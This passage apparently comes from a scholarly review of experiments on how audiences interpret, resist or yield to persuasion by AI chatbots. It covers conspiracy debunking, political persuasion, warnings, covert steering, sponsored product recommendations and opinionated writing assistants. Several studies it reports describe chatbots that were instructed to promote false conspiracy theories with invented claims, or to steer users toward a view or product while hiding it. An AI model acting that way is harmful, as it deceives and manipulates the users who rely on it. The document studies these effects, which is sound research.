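Participants also wrote little. In the first benchmark experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median participant typed 68 words over seven turns, about ten per turn, while the chatbot wrote 614. Even ten words can change the chatbot's next reply, but participants probably spent most of their time reading. They may also have been arguing silently, which a word count cannot show.

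Many participants still changed their minds, including people who began on the other side. The second benchmark experiment gives the clearest evidence, because it assigned everyone in the chatbot group to a chatbot that argued against their existing view and compared them with a placebo group. The comparison accounts for people who would have changed their answer anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26 percentage points among people who had opposed a policy and lowered it by 12 percentage points among people who had favoured one. In the 2025 study, the average conversation moved initial opponents 15.2 points, more than it moved participants as a whole, though opponents also had more room to move.

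These results contradict the strong version of the limited-effects model, in which people who oppose a message cannot be persuaded by it. They are also hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because some of the change lasted for months and people gave away real money. According to Scientific American, Rand thinks the findings go against the common belief that political views are extremely hard to change.

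The results fit Klapper's own account better than that popular version. Participants were assigned a conversation, so they couldn't avoid unwelcome messages as they normally might, which removed one part of what Klapper called the "protective net". For about nine minutes, they also lost the influence of friends and opinion leaders. Their existing opinions remained, and by themselves these gave little protection on most policies but considerably more on the choice between Harris and Trump.

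None of the experiments tested the claim that opponents would never have chosen to talk with the chatbot, because none included the free-choice group that Gaines and Kuklinski's method requires. The researchers recognise the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will sustain long, information-heavy political discussions outside a survey, and suspect that the conditions that make a chatbot most persuasive are also the hardest to achieve. Vargiu and Nai add that people outside the laboratory can ignore a source and many other messages compete for their attention.

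## How people interpret and resist a chatbot's arguments

The political experiments measured how much participants' opinions changed, but participants typed too little to show much about how they interpreted the arguments. A study of conspiracy theories is more informative because its participants explained in their own words what they believed and why, and the researchers published the conversations.

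### The DebunkBot study

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked whether evidence could change the minds of people who believed a conspiracy theory. Many psychologists doubted it because they thought conspiracy beliefs met needs, such as certainty or control, and that believers would therefore ignore facts that threatened those beliefs. Uses and gratifications research similarly explains what people do by the needs it serves.

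The experiments with the chatbot, later known as DebunkBot, had four steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence for it.
2. An AI model condensed the description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers randomly assigned the believers to three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. In one group, the model received the person's reasons and tried to talk them out of the theory. In the control group, it discussed something unrelated.
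4. Participants rated the statement again.

Participants knew they were talking with an AI. Belief fell more in the treatment group than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers detected no fading of the effect after ten days or two months, whereas most of the effect in the UK political experiments had disappeared within a month. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker examined claims made by the chatbot and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

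*Science* later attached a warning to the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and that a merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. Their main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The detailed figures above come from the original analysis. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, reports reproducing the result with students in two independent experiments.

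To find out why the conversations worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one ingredient at a time in experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Framing the exchange as a debate, or halving the length of the replies, did not detectably weaken the effect. In the second experiment, a single message that addressed the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

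Participants whose belief fell mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims. The others complained of bias or too little evidence. People may prefer to say that facts persuaded them, but the experiment in which the chatbot gave no evidence also suggests that facts mattered.

The same study tested whether family and friends protect people from persuasion, as the limited-effects model holds. Among the quarter of participants whose family and friends were most likely to share the theory, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group, while the average reduction for all participants was about 13 points. Klapper would have predicted a smaller effect in this group, but Costello and colleagues could not distinguish the overall relationship from chance.

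### What committed believers wrote back

The 2024 results also contain evidence of resistance, as belief fell by about six points, much less than average, among people who rated their theory as most important to their worldview. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own reading of the DebunkBot transcripts, in which they found that resistance was central for the participants most invested in a theory.

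Some of these participants thought the chatbot was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it could not recognize nuance and took whatever anyone wrote as the truth. Wardle and colleagues call this "negative anthropomorphism", meaning that people attribute a human failing to the software and use that failing as a reason to dismiss its arguments. Other participants argued that liberals program all AI chatbots.

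In Hall's terms, these users decoded the messages from an opposing position by judging their source. This may be a stronger defence than disputing a fact. A chatbot can answer an objection about the temperature at which steel weakens, but someone who believes its makers are biased can treat each new fact as more evidence of bias.

Wardle and colleagues also worry that a hostile conversation may reinforce the belief it was meant to weaken. Their quotations show how people reacted, but not what those people would have believed without the conversation. Costello and colleagues' randomised comparison is more informative on this question. When they divided participants by many characteristics at once, they estimated a reduction in belief in every subgroup, from about 7 to 21 points. Some individuals may still have become more convinced, because a subgroup average can hide such cases.

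There are signs of such a reaction in conversations about values. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) paired people with chatbots that favoured either more or less spending. Over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that favoured more, and a third of conservatives resisted the one that favoured less. Some of those who resisted exaggerated their original preference. In the previous section's political experiments, by contrast, initial opponents moved towards the chatbot's side on average. Both findings can hold if a large minority resists while others move a long way.

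### Whether a randomised average assumes a passive audience

Wardle and colleagues argue more broadly that experiments on AI persuasion "implicitly reproduce a stimulus–response model" that communication scholars have challenged for decades, because the experiments treat persuasion as a change that exposure to a stimulus produces inside an individual. If this criticism is right, the large effects in the previous section would come from a method that ignores what active audiences do.

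An average fall in belief doesn't show that people interpreted a chatbot's arguments in the same way. Suppose 100 people who share a belief discuss it with a chatbot. Fifty find the evidence convincing and their belief falls by 30 points, 30 ignore it and their belief doesn't change, and 20 decide that it is propaganda and their belief rises by 15 points. The average reduction is (50 × 30 − 20 × 15) ÷ 100, or 12 points, the same as if all 100 had interpreted the evidence alike and their belief had fallen by 12 points.

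A randomised experiment would estimate the average effect correctly in both cases. It does not assume that people respond alike or without thinking, because any response to the message, including rejection, is part of the effect. The average does not show why people responded as they did, though the spread of their answers gives a hint. In *Just the Facts*, ratings had a standard deviation of 15.6 before the standard conversation and 24.6 after it. Part of that increase arose because only people at or above the midpoint could enter the analysis, but it is also what one would expect if people reacted in very different ways.

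The complaint is more convincing when applied to what researchers infer from the average. In the DebunkBot study, the chatbot produced 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions, and each participant's replies influenced what it wrote next. Wardle and colleagues object that an experiment cannot control such a treatment. Researchers can still measure the effect of giving people that chatbot, but they cannot tell which part of the conversation was responsible. Experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, as *Just the Facts* did, partly address this problem.

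Wardle and colleagues also argue that persuasion depends on what people think a chatbot is. One user may imagine that it consults all available knowledge, while another regards it as a company's script. An average effect measured when most users hold the first view could predict poorly once more of them hold the second. This is a good reason to ask people what they think a chatbot is before a conversation, as Wardle and colleagues propose, although they overstate how little researchers have done so. The DebunkBot study asked participants beforehand how much they trusted generative AI, and the effects were larger among those who trusted it more. Wardle and colleagues also accept that randomised trials will remain essential.

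### Arguing less with a machine

Researchers can also test how people's ideas about chatbots affect their responses by changing those ideas. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both groups and argued against the participant's initial view. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people believed about their partner.

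People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade an AI, so they defended their own views less and became more open to the opposing view.

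Many accounts of active audiences assume that people who dislike a message will protect their opinions by producing objections to it. Tomaino's results weaken this assumption, because they suggest that people object partly to win over whoever they are talking with. If people expect to fail, they may stop objecting and lose that protection. They may be right that a chatbot can't be persuaded, since one instructed to argue one side will not switch to the other, but that is no reason to find its arguments better.

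The same belief can also end a conversation. One angry and unconvinced DebunkBot participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer". People who give up an argument may therefore accept the chatbot's claim or dismiss it, perhaps depending on how much they care about the topic, and when to exercise is central to few people's view of the world.

Other studies find no such advantage for AI. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which people reduced their conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts whether they thought their partner was an AI or a human expert. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* goes further and concludes that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being seen as AI. The comparisons aren't equivalent, because people may defer to an expert but feel free to argue with another survey participant. The effect of the AI label probably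 varies by topic.

Tomaino's comparison also does not show whether people argue less with a chatbot than with a broadcast. Viewers can't change a newsreader's mind either, but they still object silently to what they hear. An experiment to test this would need to give people the same argument as a video and as a chatbot conversation, then ask what they were thinking during each.

### Warnings about an AI's motives

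If people argue less because they have become less wary, a warning might help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short notice before they talked with a persuasive chatbot. The notice explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

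The two experiments included 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in the first, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions in the second. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view, except with people near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%), without detectably lowering participants' general trust in AI.

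The estimate of "roughly half" is less certain than that margin suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift in people's views by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction would be nearer a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain. In both calculations, a warning of a few sentences noticeably reduced the effect but left much of it intact.

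In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue. This more specific warning worked no better than the general one. Perhaps people only need a reason to be wary, and can work out the chatbot's side within a message or two.

Warnings have reduced a chatbot's influence less when the subject is conspiracy theories. One group in *Just the Facts* learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. The experiment was too small to rule out a considerably larger difference. The warnings also differed, since Orchinik and Rand's told people how a chatbot might mislead them, while this one only disclosed the AI's aim. Orchinik and Rand suggest another explanation, that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes with reasonable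 arguments on both sides. No experiment has yet tested these two explanations separately.

A warning that makes people doubt everything would also make them less likely to believe accurate information. Researchers could test for this by warning half of the participants in an experiment where some chatbots argue for true conclusions and others for false ones. If the warning halved the persuasive effect of both kinds of argument, it would have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true conclusions from false ones.

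### Whether people's scrutiny tracks the truth

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how well people tell the two kinds of argument apart. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. An AI fact-checker classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

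| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 41% |
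| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82% |

The figures compare each person's answers before and after the conversation, without a control group, although earlier studies with this method found almost no change among people who discussed something else. Chatbots that were not told to be accurate were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. These ratings are doubtful evidence that people prefer to be misled, however, because the pooled analysis of all four experiments favours the debunking chatbots.

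Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but hardly affected its debunking. Part of the reason is that it did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate information, and belief fell by 14 points. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

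These results suggest that people judge arguments by how good the evidence would be if it were true. A chatbot that can invent evidence gives them strong-looking arguments for a false theory. When it has to rely on real evidence, its case is weaker and it persuades them less. An active audience is therefore judging material it cannot check during the conversation. This agrees with the UK experiments, in which people's suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

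Accurate statements can mislead too. Even under the accuracy instruction, the chatbot could pick out suggestive facts and omit the context that would explain them, so a user who checked every claim might find nothing wrong. In the conversations where standard GPT-4o promoted a belief, that belief still rose by 11.5 points among the quarter with the most accurate claims.

A chatbot's friendly manner may discourage people from checking what it says. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify the information helped them become more sceptical.

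Scrutiny was still of some use in the conspiracy experiments. In the first one, very large changes of mind were more common in the direction of the truth. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it. After the chatbot without safeguards had promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation, in which another AI told them that the chatbot had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. Outside a study, people rarely receive a correction so promptly, or at all.

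People were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot had argued for the theory, that share rose by at most about nine points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from zero. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share something that might be false because it could damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs acquired from a chatbot may spread less readily from person to person than the two-step flow would imply. However, the posts were hypothetical, and people also share things in private, where a mistake is less damaging.

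### Experience with AI and trust in it

In these experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions. For each standard deviation increase in trust in AI, the gap between the promoting and debunking groups was 5.4 points wider. The gap was 4.2 points narrower among people who used AI more often. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

A Chinese study, *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern for experience. All 813 participants discussed their concerns about genetically modified foods with a chatbot based on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, so there was no control group. Their average attitude towards the foods rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, even though participants saw a notice on screen that AI had generated the answers and that they should judge them carefully.

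Participants who reported more experience of using AI changed their views less. For each additional point of experience on a seven-point scale, the change was about a quarter of a point smaller. Xi and colleagues suggest that regular users have seen AI make more mistakes and expect more of its answers. But among people who began with a poor view of the foods' risks, those who thought they understood AI well changed their views more than others, perhaps because understanding it made them trust it.

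Greater trust in scientists was also associated with smaller changes in attitude, even though the chatbot presented the scientific consensus. People who trusted scientists already had more favourable attitudes, so their attitudes had less room to improve. Among people who began with a poor view, trust in scientists made no detectable difference.

None of these studies assigned people to have more or less experience with chatbots, so frequent users may resist for some other reason. In the conspiracy experiments, more educated people were also slightly harder to persuade. If experience does build resistance, a single conversation may have less effect as chatbots become familiar. But familiarity could also increase trust, which makes people easier to persuade. The estimate for frequent users combines conversations that argued for and against the conspiracy theories, so it doesn't show whether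 experience helps people recognise a false argument or only makes them harder to convince of anything.

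## Hidden persuasion in chatbots that people use for their own ends

The chatbots in these experiments mostly just offered people an argument. Outside a study, people use chatbots to get a recipe, a draft email or an explanation, and a developer could slip arguments into the answers. In Science News, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Hidden persuasion of this kind does not have to attract an audience, because people have already come for something else, but it may still fail to persuade them.

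### An eight-week field experiment

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning one whose plan is filed in advance. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

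Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-choice question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The smaller figure may not differ from zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's initial attitudes would narrow it. By this rough calculation, the hidden arguments had at most about a third of the effect of one overt conversation.

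Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, since no chatbot can make its users sit through an open attempt to persuade them. The comparison supports this, but the two figures measure different things. The figure for overt persuasion is the effect on people who were exposed to it, because the researcher arranged the conversation. The effect of hidden persuasion is tiny, but it is averaged over everyone who used the modified chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. That average already accounts for how many users the persuasion reaches, so it is the better guide to how such a chatbot would affect its users as a whole.

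### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Perhaps the policy seldom came up. If hidden arguments reached only a tenth of the users, an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations would mean an effect of 0.34 on those users, almost as much as an overt conversation. If they reached half, the effect on each person reached would be about 0.07. The average is therefore consistent with either a large effect on a few users or a small effect on all of them.

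The people who received the hidden persuasion may also have been harder to sway, because someone who brings up an economic policy with a chatbot probably knows and cares more about it than the average participant. By contrast, everyone assigned to the overt conversation discussed the policy, whether or not they would have raised it themselves.

Users could also steer the conversation back to their own task. A person who wants help with a tax form can ignore a remark about tax policy and ask about the next box. In the overt conversation, the policy was the subject, so users had less of a separate task to return to.

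Hidden arguments may be less persuasive because the stream of checkable claims that Hackenburg and colleagues think makes AI persuasive would look odd in a reply about another topic. Models also may not reliably follow instructions to persuade covertly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten test runs, even though the instructions asked for open rather than hidden advocacy.

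Of the possible explanations, the experiment tests resistance best. The groups were alike at the start, and an AI that argued openly changed one group's views substantially, so participants would not have rejected every AI argument about the policy. Those who used the hidden chatbot may still have noticed its slant and resented it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who saw it pushed back more. But the hidden chatbot came with no such message, and Tomaino found that people tend to argue less when they think their partner is an AI. Even a 28% reduction would leave most of the open AI's effect in place.

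Timing may also have contributed. The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use, while a hidden argument could appear in the first week, so its effect could have weeks to fade.

The three averages rule out general resistance but cannot distinguish between the other explanations. Researchers could examine the conversations to see how often the policy came up and how long users stayed on it after the first argument. To measure how much concealment reduced the persuasive effect, they would need another group whose chatbot argued openly at the same points.

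### Recommendations that shoppers asked for

Hidden steering had a much larger effect when it concerned the task people were using the chatbot for. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

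| What participants used | Share choosing a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

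Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books. The large increase came from instructing the model to persuade. When the model also had to hide its persuasion, the effect fell by about 60%, to about 14 percentage points above the 26.8% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described everything neutrally. This supports the idea that hidden arguments are weaker, although the researchers ran the concealed version a few weeks after the open one, with new participants.

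The warning and labels reduced the effect by less than six points, and the researchers could not distinguish this from no reduction. Warnings about political chatbots have worked better. One possible reason is that a reader choosing among unfamiliar books has no existing preference to defend, and a sponsored novel may be as good as any other.

The chatbot seems to have succeeded partly by underselling the books that were not sponsored. It wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, and it often attached caveats to the others or described them flatly. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions. Enthusiastic praise, which almost every sponsored book received, had no detectable association with their choices. The chatbot adapted its tactics to each shopper, so these correlations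 do not establish what caused the choices. If the caveats and flat descriptions did influence shoppers, someone who learns to distrust a sales pitch will still miss much of the steering.

When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. They infer that the chatbot had created real conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so few can have cared much about the book they chose. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of participants in each group with a persuasive chatbot gave up a book they had first decided to keep.

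The set-up also made it easier for the chatbot to persuade participants. The researchers asked them not to look up the books on the web, which left them with no competing source of advice. Someone buying a car or a pension would have more at stake and could seek advice elsewhere.

### Slanted answers to political questions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of experiment on politics in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans an assistant running on GPT-3.5, which they had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants sent it at least three messages in each of two tasks.

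In one task, participants learned about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Four in five opened by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the assistant's opinion. On subjects that conservatives usually favour, the odds of moving further in a conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative assistant as for Democrats who used the neutral one. The liberal assistant moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction.

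The conservative assistant also reduced both parties' support for topics that liberals usually favour. The liberal assistant had no extra effect on those topics because even the supposedly neutral one had moved people to the left. An assistant can therefore be slanted without anyone intending it.

In the other task, participants acted as mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a first budget to the assistant for comment, discussed it and then submitted a final one. Nearly half asked the assistant for its opinion. Between the first and final budgets, Democrats with the conservative assistant cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal assistant raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Most of these changes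 differed clearly from those made with the neutral assistant.

The slanted assistants emphasised different considerations, such as safety and veterans' sacrifices for one and fairness for the other, but did not use noticeably different persuasive techniques. This difference in emphasis resembles agenda-setting and the selective coverage of partisan television. About 54% of the people with a slanted assistant recognised its bias. They were not detectably less influenced than the rest, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations.

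People have few existing opinions to defend on obscure subjects, as Klapper's exception for new issues would predict. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* used defence spending instead, on which many Americans already have a view. Moderates tended to follow a chatbot that favoured lower spending, especially when it talked about what else the money could do at home. Liberals who resisted a chatbot that favoured higher spending often cited social welfare or their opposition to war, so relevance to the conversation does not overcome every existing opinion. The researchers also worry that users may later mistake an argument the chatbot introduced for one they had worked out themselves.

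Outsiders can also slant a chatbot's answers. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes how chatbots gave little information about Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Lloyd then published a page of questions and answers on the campaign website, and the chatbots' answers later linked the candidate's personal history to the campaign's policy goals. A voter who asks about Lloyd now receives some of the campaign's account presented as information. That may just make the answer more complete, and the example gives no evidence that it changed a vote.

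### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant that completes people's sentences is even more closely involved in what they are doing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 participants to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that the researchers had configured to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

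*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it as people who wrote alone. Those who had the assistant were also more likely to express its opinion in a survey afterwards. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have entrenched views, and they put other questions between the writing and the main survey question to make participants less likely to guess the study's purpose.

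*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a 2026 study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, covered harder subjects, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by people with felony convictions, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about such issues with the help of biased AI suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

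Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions changed opinions more than a set of ready-made arguments did, and that warnings before or after the task did not prevent the change. It says the researchers attribute the change in opinion to users writing the biased view themselves, because people tend to adopt positions they have put into their own words.

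That cannot be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, opinions moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation, that people who write with AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ideas on the screen. A writer who rejects a suggestion about wrongful executions has still spent a moment thinking about them instead of something else. Zaller's model would predict a change of opinion here, because the suggestion has made that consideration easier to recall.

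This influence need not involve a persuader. Jakesch and colleagues call it "latent persuasion" and point out that a model may favour one opinion by accident. The user is a very active audience, since they are writing the message, but the assistant influences what they write about.

### Whether relevance to the request explains the difference

These results fit the hypothesis that hidden persuasion is weak when it is unrelated to the user's purpose and stronger when it is part of what the user asked for. A shopper needs a recommendation and a writer needs the next sentence, so ignoring the persuasion means losing some of the help. The remark about Kamala Harris's dinner is easy to skip because the recipe works without it.

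But the experiments differ in more than relevance. In the shopping, budget and writing studies, the researchers set the task, which guaranteed that the subject came up, and measured the result within minutes. In the field experiment, participants chose their own topics over eight weeks. Differences between the results may therefore reflect how strong a hidden argument was, how likely participants were to receive one, and how long its effect had to fade.

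The field experiment is not a clear example of irrelevant steering either. Kalla's chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and a user who asked directly about the policy would have received the slant as part of the answer. The average effect may be small because people rarely ask about one particular economic policy, in which case it is mainly evidence about how many users the slant reached.

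A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell why the effect was so small. Suppose concealment removes 60% of an argument's effect, as it did in the bookshop, and 40% of the rest survives for a month, as in the 2025 UK experiments. The overt effect of 0.36 standard deviations would fall to about 0.06, which a sample of this size could not clearly distinguish from the observed 0.034. Concealment and fading might therefore explain the result even if every user had received one hidden argument a month before the survey. If users received many arguments, some of them recent, the small effect can't be due to hidden arguments being rare, and each argument must have been very weak. Figures from choosing a novel may not apply to economic policy, but the calculation shows that the small effect need not have a single cause.

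Relevance alone does not make steering work. Showing sponsored books first was fully relevant to the shoppers, but it barely changed their choices unless the chatbot also argued for the books. To test whether relevance makes hidden persuasion more effective, researchers could expose all participants to the same hidden arguments about one policy. Half would complete a task that depends on the policy and half a task that only mentions it, and researchers would question both groups after the same delay. If both groups' views shifted equally, relevance would affect how many people encounter hidden persuasion but not how well it works.

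The field experiment leaves other designs untested. It covered one economic policy, but a developer could slant answers on hundreds of subjects, so that most users would encounter some of them. A chatbot that raised the policy itself would have more opportunities to persuade, but it might annoy people or reveal its purpose. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, whereas people may use the same assistant for years and could become more trusting or more suspicious of it. Few users may ask about a given economic policy in an ordinary month, but many more may ask about candidates just before an election, and a chatbot could then slant its answers without having to raise the subject itself.

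## Getting voters to talk with a campaign chatbot

Unlike with Kalla's hidden chatbot, a campaign that argues openly has to persuade people to start talking. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost in a 2025 paper, since published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the published estimate is $48–75 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends almost entirely on one assumption about advertisements.

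### The price of a persuaded voter

The calculation divides the cost of exposing one person by the lasting effect on that person. In the immigration experiment, the chatbot's effect on support for in-state college tuition was still about five points after five weeks, and a three-minute video of a teacher did equally well. If real voters responded the same way, a campaign would gain one supporter for every 20 people exposed.

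Real viewers pay less attention than survey participants, who had to watch the video and were told to concentrate. Chen and colleagues therefore asked academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The twelve who replied gave answers from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest figure, which cut the video's lasting effect from five points to 0.05, but they made no similar reduction for the chatbot.

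The researchers used practitioners' estimate of $50 per thousand advertisement views as the cost of exposure. They measured the chatbot's cost by recruiting people in three ways: a Meta advertisement inviting people to chat, a second offering them a dollar to chat, and Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation.

| Method | Cost per person exposed | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
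|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The result depends heavily on how much of the advertisement's effect survives outside the survey. If 1% survives, a persuaded voter costs $100. At the experts' median of 14%, the cost is about $7, far below any of the chatbot figures. The advertisement becomes cheaper than even the Prolific chatbot once a little over 2% of its effect survives. Google's own prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views would also lower the cost per persuaded voter, to between $5 and $16 even with the harshest discount.

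Chen and colleagues had reasons for their choice, since campaign contact often has minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook also makes a very small effect believable. Their decision not to reduce the chatbot's effect is harder to justify. A person who types replies is probably paying attention, but the Meta calculations count anyone who made a single statement, whereas the median survey participant took four turns. The researchers acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, so the published range is best read as a case favourable to chatbots.

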